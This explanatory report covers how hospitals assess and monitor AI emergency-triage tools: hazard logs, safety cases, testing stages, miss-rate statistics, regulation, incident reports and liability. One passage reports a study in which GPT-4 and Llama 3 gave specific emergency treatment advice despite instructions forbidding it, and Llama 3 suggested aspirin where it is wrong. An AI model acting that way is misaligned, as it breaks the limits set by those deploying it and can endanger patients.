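| Safeguards | The software gives no level until someone enters a blood pressure, and never recommends level 3 or below if it is low. Nurses can raise any level without permission. Staff repeat vital signs every 30 minutes for level 3 patients with a possible infection. |
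| Rating after safeguards | Major, low likelihood: 3 |

Rating **severity** requires the least new evidence. In the Kaiser study of antibiotic timing, about a quarter of the patients with septic shock died, so death is a plausible result. The safeguards don't change this rating, because they make a death less likely but no less serious.

Estimating the **likelihood before safeguards** requires knowing how often the tool gives level 3 or below to past patients with septic shock and a normal temperature, and how long such patients then wait for treatment. If the tool would underrate 20 such patients a year at this hospital and each waited an extra half-hour for antibiotics, the earlier estimate of one extra death per 110 patients implies one extra death every five or six years, rising to about three every four years if the extra wait were two hours.

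The matrix doesn't specify whether likelihood applies to each patient or to the hospital over several years. One death per 110 patients could be rated low for each patient, but a death every five or six years is certainly possible for the hospital. The team should choose one meaning before it rates anything, so that it can't choose the meaning that gives the more convenient rating.

**Likelihood after safeguards** requires evidence that the safeguards work on a real shift. The software rule is easy to test with made-up patients. The hospital needs to audit how many repeat vital signs were taken on time when the department was full. Without local data, the nurse's judgement should count for little as a safeguard. Sivanathan and colleagues report that, in the study of LLM advice at Kenyan clinics, clinicians fully or partly followed the harmful advice in 59% of cases.

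Each safeguard also has gaps and drawbacks. The software rule can't help a patient whose blood pressure is still normal on arrival, so he depends on the repeat measurements. The rule may also delay triage while a nurse looks for a working blood pressure cuff, and that delay needs its own entry.

The rating is 3 both before and after the safeguards, because a major harm is rated 3 in the matrix at both medium and low likelihood. The safeguards could prevent four in five of these deaths without changing the rating, so a hospital should record its estimate of deaths next to it. To lower the rating to 2, the hospital would have to show that the chance of death is negligible, which is very hard for an emergency this rare.

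### The same tool in a full department

A team that considers only the patient being assessed will probably rate a false alarm as a minor harm, because the patient has an unnecessary blood test and some worry. Even if false alarms are highly likely, the risk score is only 2.

The entry looks very different if the team includes everyone else in the department.

| | |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The tool recommends level 2 for many patients who don't need it while every monitored bed is full |
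| Causes | The hospital chose the threshold using average days. In a flu outbreak, many patients have a fast pulse. Nurses are reluctant to lower a level that the software recommended. |
| Effect | Patients with real emergencies queue behind false alarms, and those whom the tool missed wait even longer. Several could die. |
| Rating before safeguards | Catastrophic, low likelihood: 4 |
| Safeguards | A doctor briefly examines flagged patients and can lower their level. A senior nurse ranks patients within level 2. One resuscitation cubicle stays free. Staff switch the tool off if false alarms pass an agreed limit. |
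| Rating after safeguards | Catastrophic, very low likelihood: 3 |

Another team might rate the severity as major, reasoning that one bad evening is more likely to cause one death than several. At low likelihood, that would lower the first rating from 4 to 3, so the decision to use the tool could depend on this choice.

The hospital could support the first likelihood rating by simulating its queue with its own arrival times and the tool's false-alarm rate on busy days. To support the second, it would need to show that urgent patients wait no longer on crowded shifts with the tool than without it, and that doctors take only minutes to lower a level that was set too high. Incident reports are unlikely to help. If a patient with a torn aorta dies in the waiting room, staff may report the long wait, but they probably won't trace it to three false alarms earlier that evening.

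Until the hospital has this evidence, it shouldn't claim that the likelihood is very low. The rating therefore stays at 4, and the hospital shouldn't run the tool when the department is full.

The two entries also need to be assessed together, because software that raised the level of every patient with a missing measurement would reduce the first risk but increase the second.

### The safety case

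A safety case brings these entries together in one argument. The argument supports a main claim, such as "this tool is acceptably safe for recommending ESI levels to triage nurses in this department". The main claim depends on supporting claims that the team has found the important hazards and reduced each to an acceptable level. Each supporting claim rests on evidence, such as a test result or an audit. Someone who doubts the main claim can trace it to the evidence and find the weakest piece.

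A good safety case also compares the tool with current practice, which the risk matrix doesn't do. Nurses at Kaiser placed about 30% of patients with septic shock below the two most urgent levels. A tool that placed only 20% that low would be better overall, but it might miss some patients whom a nurse would have recognised by sight. The safety case should count both the emergencies that only the tool would catch and those that only a nurse would catch.

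*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) recommends assessing the whole system instead of the model alone, and considering equity and privacy alongside safety. For a triage tool, the safety case would then need a separate claim, with its own evidence, about how often the tool misses urgent cases in groups whose records have gaps.

The best published example comes from intensive care. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) assesses the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. The team, which included several of the system's developers, worked with clinical experts to define four hazardous decisions, two of them undertreatment and two overtreatment. They then counted how often doctors in an American database had made each one.

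| Hazardous decision | Times the situation arose | Doctors made the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Very low blood pressure: no vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| Very low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid: no fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
| High blood pressure: maximum vasopressor | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid: maximum fluid | 9,409 | 37.4% |

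Doctors made 21,489 hazardous decisions across about 984,000 recorded decision points, and the original AI would have made 20,079. Festor and colleagues then retrained the system with a penalty for each hazardous decision, which reduced the number to 18,929, or 12% fewer than the doctors. The retrained system recommended more low doses of vasopressors, perhaps because the penalty discouraged leaving low blood pressure untreated.

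The study shows how a team can turn a hazard into a measurable requirement and then change the model to meet it, but it is weaker evidence that the AI Clinician is safe. The 12% figure comes from the training data, and the penalty targeted the same four decisions that the team then counted. More than 18,000 hazardous recommendations also remained.

Some of the doctors' "hazardous" decisions were probably deliberate. Doctors may want high blood pressure in some patients with a brain bleed, and the patients whose low blood pressure they left untreated tended to be less ill otherwise. Festor and colleagues didn't test whether avoiding these decisions improved survival, or how clinicians would respond to the advice. They describe their approach as necessary but not sufficient.

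A complete public safety case for an emergency department triage tool is hard to find. Makers and hospitals in England may well have written some, but outsiders can't check the reasoning unless they are published. One of the closest later examples is Aftab's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)*, which includes a hazard log and safety case for an automated agent that talks to NHS hospital patients. A smaller example in the thesis, an agent that advises on insulin for diabetes in pregnancy, addresses the hazards of giving a wrong dose and giving no dose in separate arguments. A triage tool's safety case needs to separate overtriage and undertriage in the same way.

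### What each kind of test can show

Evidence for a safety case usually builds up in stages, from tests that can't affect patients to tests that can.

| Stage | What it adds | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Past records | Miss rates for many patients, including rare conditions | Whether the same data are available in time at triage |
| Records from other hospitals | Whether the tool works on different patients and records | How it will work in this department |
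| Silent trial | Whether it works on live, incomplete data | How staff respond to it |
| Supervised pilot | Whether staff notice its errors, and what happens to the queue | Rare harms, or whether the tool caused a change |
| Randomised trial | Whether patients fare better or worse because of the tool | Very rare harms, unless the trial is huge |

In a silent trial, the hospital runs the tool on live patients but hides its output from staff. This exposes problems that don't show up in past records. For example, a nurse may enter the vital signs ten minutes after choosing a triage level, but the database will later show both as part of the same triage. Because staff don't see the output, it can't influence the care that researchers later use to judge whether the tool was right. The hospital should decide beforehand what to do if the tool flags a patient whom staff seem to have missed.

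A prospective study can also improve the reference standard. For the Swiss RemEDy project, Sibilio and colleagues plan to have trained experts watch triage live in seven departments and note the correct urgency level. The experts will see the same patient as the nurse, including signs that are not written in the record. Recruitment was due to run from October 2026 to June 2027.

Before a pilot, simulation lets a team plant dangerous errors without putting patients at risk. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* is a study protocol for AI that recognises cardiac arrest in emergency calls. The study is designed to measure users' workload and how quickly they recognise the arrest and act, without connecting the system to live ambulance services.

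A tool can be tested in a supervised pilot, where patients use it but their care doesn't depend on it. Scarborough Hospital in northern England began a six-month pilot of DAISY, a prototype humanoid robot that carries out an initial assessment, according to Building Better Healthcare's *Scarborough Hospital unveils DAISY, the AI robot triage system* (2025). Adults who agree to take part use the robot while they wait for the usual human triage, as Veeva's *DAISY Diagnostic AI System for Robotic and Automated Triage and Assessment* explains. This protects patients, but it doesn't show what would happen if staff relied on the robot.

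Pilots can also exclude the patients who matter most for assessing safety. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a study in which AMIE, a conversational AI system, took the histories of 100 urgent-care patients. Clinic staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care, and a physician supervised every conversation. These precautions were sensible for a first study, but because of them it provides almost no evidence about missed emergencies.

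Few tools reach the last stage of assessment. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies of LLMs in medicine up to late 2025, of which only 19 were prospective randomised trials with real-world data.

### No misses among 26 emergencies

Even a large test may contain few emergencies. For *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, Zhou and Li (2026) built a test set of 300 messages that patients had sent to an online health service. Only 26 were emergencies, even though Zhou and Li had used keywords to find more of the urgent messages.

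Even if a tool caught all 26 emergencies, that result couldn't rule out, with 95% confidence, that it misses nearly one in nine. A tool with a true miss rate of m has a (1 − m)ⁿ chance of catching n emergencies in a row. With a miss rate of 11%, the chance of catching all 26 is 0.89²⁶, or about 5%.

A tool with a perfect score on n cases could still plausibly have a miss rate as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. The last column of the table assumes that 3% of visits are emergencies.

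| Emergencies tested, none missed | Miss rate could still be | Visits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 10.9% | about 870 |
| 100 | 3.0% | about 3,300 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100,000 |

A department with 50,000 visits a year would need about ten weeks to collect 10,000 visits. To identify missed emergencies, someone would also have to find out what happened to the patients the tool didn't flag, including those who went home. If the tool missed one emergency, the department would need a sample of about 475 emergencies, or nearly 16,000 visits, to rule out a miss rate of 1%.

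Studies planned for other purposes are often too small to measure how often a tool misses emergencies. Sibilio and colleagues estimate that they need at least 2,152 patients to build a model that predicts mistriage. If 3% of those patients were emergencies, the study would include about 65 emergencies. Even if a tool caught all of them, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 4.5%.

Testing a tool on subgroups takes many more visits. If one emergency in ten involves a patient who needs an interpreter, ruling out a 1% miss rate for those patients takes 100,000 visits. If one visit in 2,000 (an invented figure) involves septic shock with a normal temperature, testing the hazard-log entry above would take 600,000 visits.

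No single hospital can run a silent trial that large, so for rare conditions the evidence has to come from the past records of many hospitals. The Kaiser data, with 5.3 million visits, would include about 2,650 such patients at that rate.

A triage tool is very unlikely to miss fewer than 1% of emergencies, since the better ones miss far more than that in tests. If a tool missed 30 of 300 emergencies, its true miss rate would probably be between 7% and 14%. The safety case would then depend on showing that staff catch most of those errors in time. Thirty misses are too few to estimate that share precisely. If staff caught 27 of them, the true share could be anywhere from about three quarters to nearly all.

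## What do regulators require, and how is a tool watched in use?

Regulators in the United States and the European Union generally treat software that warns staff of an emergency as a medical device, so its maker has legal duties. Those duties don't ensure that anyone notices if the tool gets worse after launch. A hospital therefore has to collect its own performance figures and decide in advance when to switch the tool off.

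### When advice counts as a device in the United States

American law exempts some clinical decision support software from device regulation. FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains the four conditions software must meet to qualify.

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as an ECG trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and treatment guidelines.
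3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they needn't rely mainly on the software.

Scan-prioritising software fails the first condition. Time-critical advice fails the fourth, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the reasons for it. The FDA also says that urgency makes automation bias worse. Its examples of devices include software that detects sepsis or stroke and alerts a clinician.

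The 2022 version of the guidance dealt with time-critical advice under the third condition, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). The revised version moves it out of that condition, which makes little difference to emergency tools. In *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the law firm Covington sees no fundamental shift towards deregulation.

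Whether FDA enforces its device rules against software can depend on how urgent the decision is. The agency doesn't intend to enforce them against a program that predicts heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicts heart problems within the next 24 hours, the rules apply. FDA also won't enforce them against software that recommends a single antibiotic, if no other choice is clinically appropriate and the software meets the remaining conditions. In septic shock the antibiotic must be chosen quickly, so the same software would probably need to comply.

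The guidance has no example of a tool that recommends an ESI level. Such a tool is probably a device too, because a triage nurse has only a few minutes and the level affects how long a sick patient waits. A maker could argue that it isn't a device because a nurse can quickly check the advice against the ESI's four questions. The guidance also isn't legally binding.

A tool that counts as a medical device has not necessarily been tested on patients. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. They found a clinical performance study for 505 of them and none for 218. The information was missing for the other 180.

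### A chatbot with no stated medical purpose

Whether software counts as a medical device depends on what its maker intends it for. A company can sell a chatbot for general use, but a doctor can still ask it how to treat a patient with sepsis.

In an early test, instructions did not reliably stop language models from giving device-like advice. *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2024) tested GPT-4 and Llama 3 five times on each of five emergencies: a cardiac arrest, sepsis, a severe allergic reaction, a stroke and an opioid overdose. Both models had been told that they were not authorised as devices and must not give specific diagnoses or treatment orders, especially in emergencies. GPT-4 gave device-like advice in every response and Llama 3 in 52%. Both models are long out of date, and newer ones may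 follow such instructions better.

Obeying the instruction would not always have been safer. If a model had obeyed by not suggesting naloxone, the antidote to opioids, the patient could have stopped breathing. Weissman and colleagues judged all the advice clinically appropriate, but their table lists aspirin as Llama 3's suggestion for the allergic reaction, the stroke and the overdose. Aspirin treats neither an allergic reaction nor an overdose, and it can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding.

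A hospital that lets staff consult a general chatbot about urgent patients should therefore assess that use itself, whatever purpose the maker states. Chatbots that advise patients have a different status because the FDA counts software that gives medical recommendations to patients or carers as a device, although it doesn't enforce the rules against all such software.

### Two sets of rules in the European Union

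The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software with a medical purpose. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher, and an independent body must assess it before sale. If those decisions could cause death or irreversible harm, the software is in class III, the highest risk class.

The AI Act adds a second set of rules. Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, and keep technical records. They must also state how accurate the system is and design it so that people can oversee it and stay aware of automation bias.

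Hospitals must follow the maker's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system poses a risk to health even when staff use it as instructed, they must inform the maker and the authorities and suspend its use.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, delayed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026, just before they were due to begin, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports. According to the law firm VdA, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is part of a regulated product or its safety components. A triage tool that is also a medical device appears to fit both descriptions, so a cautious maker would prepare for the earlier date. In the meantime,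 medical device law still applies.

### Proposals in the United Kingdom

The UK also regulates medical software as a device, but makers can self-declare their products as Class I, the lowest-risk class. A national commission found that many AI products enter the market this way and that some may need more oversight, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*.

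The commission, which advises the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), published its recommendations in September 2026. It proposes that new AI models first work under close supervision and get fuller authorisation only after performing well (MHRA, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, 2026). It also wants continuous monitoring, public access to incident reports, and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA. The recommendations are not law, and the government has not yet responded to them.

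### What a hospital should measure

No single measure shows whether a triage tool is still safe. Each measure below can give early warning of a different problem, but can also mislead.

| Measure | What a rise may mean | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Undertriage of patients who became critically ill | The tool or the staff are missing more emergencies | Patients who died at home may not appear |
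| Overtriage, on quiet and busy shifts | More false alarms, and longer waits for others | Caution may be justified even if the patient turns out well |
| Levels that nurses override | Worse advice, or nurses who distrust it | A fall can mean better advice or less checking |
| Returns within 72 hours that end in admission | Doctors are sending sick patients home | Some patients go to another hospital |
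| Transfers from a ward to intensive care within 24 hours | Staff underestimated how ill patients were | Some patients deteriorate without warning |

The hospital should calculate each measure separately for groups whose records may have gaps, such as patients who need an interpreter. It should also count nurses' upward and downward overrides separately, because lowering a patient's triage level carries a different risk from raising it.

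Next, the hospital needs to set limits that trigger an investigation. Suppose a department has 50,000 visits a year and 3% of them are emergencies, or about 125 a month. With the tool in use, staff normally undertriage 20% of these patients, or 25 a month. Chance will often move that number by four or five. If the hospital investigates whenever the monthly count reaches 34, chance will trigger an investigation about once every three years. If the true rate rises to 30%, the count will reach the limit in about four months out of five.

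The same method works badly for small groups. If one emergency in ten involves a patient who needs an interpreter, there are only 12 or 13 such cases a month. A comparable limit would be six misses, and a rise in the miss rate from 20% to 30% would trigger it in only about one month in seven. The hospital would do better to pool data from several months or several hospitals, and have clinicians review every serious miss in that group.

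Suspending the tool should require a higher rate of missed emergencies than investigating it, because switching it off has risks too. If a department's nurses missed about a third of emergencies before the tool arrived, as nurses at Kaiser did, a rise in misses from 20% to 30% with the tool would be a reason to find the cause, but suspending the tool could lead to even more misses. The miss rate before the tool was introduced is therefore a sensible limit for suspension.

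A single case of some faults, such as attaching one patient's vital signs to another patient, justifies suspending the tool immediately. To do that safely, the department needs nurses who can still triage confidently without it. The industry body techUK has asked the MHRA to define expectations for monitoring these tools in use, including what should trigger escalation.

### How a tool gets worse without breaking

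A tool can become less accurate even if its code doesn't change. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two causes. In covariate shift, the mix of patients changes, as when a care home opens nearby and more frail people arrive. In concept drift, the relationship between patients' data and their conditions changes. During a flu outbreak, for example, a fever and a fast pulse are less likely to indicate sepsis than they were in the training data.

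Changes to the records can do similar damage. If a new record system sends temperatures in Fahrenheit to a model that expects Celsius, every patient will seem to have an impossible fever. That fault is easy to spot, but it is harder to notice when nurses start entering blood pressure ten minutes later than before and the tool usually calculates its score without it.

The maker may also change the software. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-approved AI devices for radiology had received version updates. An update can improve a tool on average and still make it miss more strokes. Before installing an update, a hospital could run the old and new versions on the same past cases and review every patient whose triage level changes.

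Checking the data that go into a tool gives faster warning of problems than waiting for outcomes. A hospital can count missing blood pressure readings every morning, but it may take weeks to learn that a discharged patient has died. The hospital still needs to track patient outcomes, because normal-looking data don't rule out concept drift, a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome the tool predicts.

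### When a warning prevents what it predicted

Successful warnings make a tool look worse than it is. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without extra care. The tool flags 100 patients, including 40 of those 50, and prompt treatment prevents 20 of those 40 from deteriorating.

| | Without extra care | In the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
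| Deteriorating patients whom the tool flagged | 40 of 50 (80%) | 20 of 30 (67%) |

The 20 patients whom treatment saved look like false alarms. The tool's sensitivity also seems to have fallen, because those 20 no longer count as emergencies while the ten patients it missed still do. The tool would have scored better if staff had ignored all its warnings.

The danger grows if the maker retrains the model on these records. The new version may estimate such patients' risk at 20% instead of 40%. If the decision threshold is 30%, it will stop flagging them, staff will stop treating them early, and the share who deteriorate will return to 40%.

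A warning can also cause the outcome it predicts. A doctor may admit a patient to intensive care partly because the tool flagged them, and the admission then counts as a correct prediction. Both errors can occur in the same department, so a hospital can't correct its figures by simply raising or lowering them.

One remedy is to have clinicians who don't know the outcome judge whether the warning was justified. Another, which needs many patients, is to compare those just above the decision threshold with those just below it. The two groups should be about equally ill, so if those above it do better, the warnings probably help. Where it is ethical, the most convincing check is to show the warnings for a random half of patients, as the trial of Epic's sepsis alert did.

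### What incident reports record

Reports of harm from AI contain very little about triage. For the years 2010 to 2023, Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports in the FDA's main database of device incidents to AI devices. More than 98% concerned fewer than five products, and most involved a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor that people use themselves.

The database had classified two of the 943 events as deaths, but both reports stated that the death was unrelated to the device. Every report lacked the location of the event, so nobody can use that field to identify incidents in emergency departments. The categories also fit AI badly, because a tool that misses more emergencies among older patients is working as its makers built it and hasn't malfunctioned in the usual sense.

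*From model failure to system harm* cites another set of 266 reports on machine-learning devices, of which 16% described actual harm and 4% described near misses. These percentages are shares of reports. They can't be used to estimate the risk to patients, because the reports don't include how many times staff used the devices.

Injury reports for the TruDi system, which guides surgeons during sinus operations, show why it matters how often a tool is used. Aaj News' *AI-enhanced medical device faces scrutiny after injury reports* (2026), a Reuters story, states that the FDA received eight reports in the roughly three years before the maker added AI and at least 100 in the roughly four years after. That is about nine times as many per year. If surgeons also used the system nine times as often, the rate of reports per operation didn't change. The company that now owns TruDi says the reports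 show only that the system was in use when something went wrong, according to Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*.

Ren and colleagues found that makers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices, half of them within 15 months of authorisation. The most common recorded problem was with how people used the device (12 of the 43), followed by software problems (11). Makers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware but only 2.1% of stand-alone software, so AI may have had little to do with many of the recalls.

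Emergency departments appear in Pennsylvania's incident reports. The state's Patient Safety Authority (2025) looked at a limited sample of events involving AI, mostly software that monitors patients, reads images or takes dictation. In most of these events, AI had helped to prevent or detect the problem. Staff can easily see that an alarm caught a patient climbing out of bed, but they are much less likely to trace a long wait to a low risk score.

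HSSIB, which investigates patient safety in England, is examining AI that takes notes during consultations and expects to report in summer 2027. It warns in *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* that the routes for recognising and reporting AI incidents may not yet be mature enough to identify new risks. In the United States, the safety organisation ECRI has opened its reporting network to AI errors and near misses. This should produce more cases to learn from, but not the rates at which errors and near misses occur.

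The small number of reports about triage tools is therefore not evidence that the tools are safe. Hospitals could make future reports much more useful by recording the tool's advice, its version and the nurse's final triage level for every patient. An investigator could then check whether AI was involved, even if nobody suspected it at the time, and would know how many patients the tool had assessed.

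### Who answers for an error?

Suppose the tool assigns triage level 3 to a patient with septic shock because it didn't receive his blood pressure, and his treatment is delayed. The maker had designed the software to fill in a normal value when a reading is missing. The hospital had changed its record system without testing the connection to the tool. The nurse saw that the patient was grey and sweating but accepted the level. The maker, the hospital or the nurse could have prevented the delay.

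The UK commission asked who should be liable for such harm and got conflicting answers. MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026) summarises 761 responses from patients, clinicians, companies and others. Some respondents would hold the clinician liable, some the hospital or other provider, and some the maker. Respondents agreed much more widely that responsibility for safe use should be shared. MHRA's *National AI Commission 2nd meeting public minutes* record that the commissioners agreed unclear liability is a significant obstacle to adoption.

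The argument that clinicians should be held responsible because they make the decision and can see the patient is weakest for triage. The FDA regulates time-critical software partly because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review its reasoning, so it would be inconsistent to blame a nurse for not doing that review. Fear of blame can also lead nurses to follow bad advice. But a nurse who ignores obvious signs of shock is still at fault, because she would have been at fault without the software.

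Dividing responsibility according to what each party controls seems fairer, and several respondents to the commission proposed something similar. The maker would be responsible for the model, its updates and its stated limits. The hospital would be responsible for the threshold, the data connections, staffing and monitoring, and the nurse for what she could reasonably notice in the time she had. HTN reports that the commission recommends contracts state which risk controls the maker and the hospital are each responsible for, so that frontline staff don't carry the whole burden.

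A contract can't settle what a court will decide, and American courts have few precedents. *Malpractice Claims Involving AI Tools Are Emerging* (Kusterbeck, 2024) describes a study of 51 cases in which patients alleged physical injury from AI or other software. One of the study's researchers said it was uncertain how courts would divide liability. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes claims against makers easier in one respect, by explicitly treating software as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law.

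None of these approaches helps much when false alarms about other patients delay someone's care and that person is injured as a result. The tool may have judged the injured patient correctly, so the family would have to show that the false alarms caused the delay.
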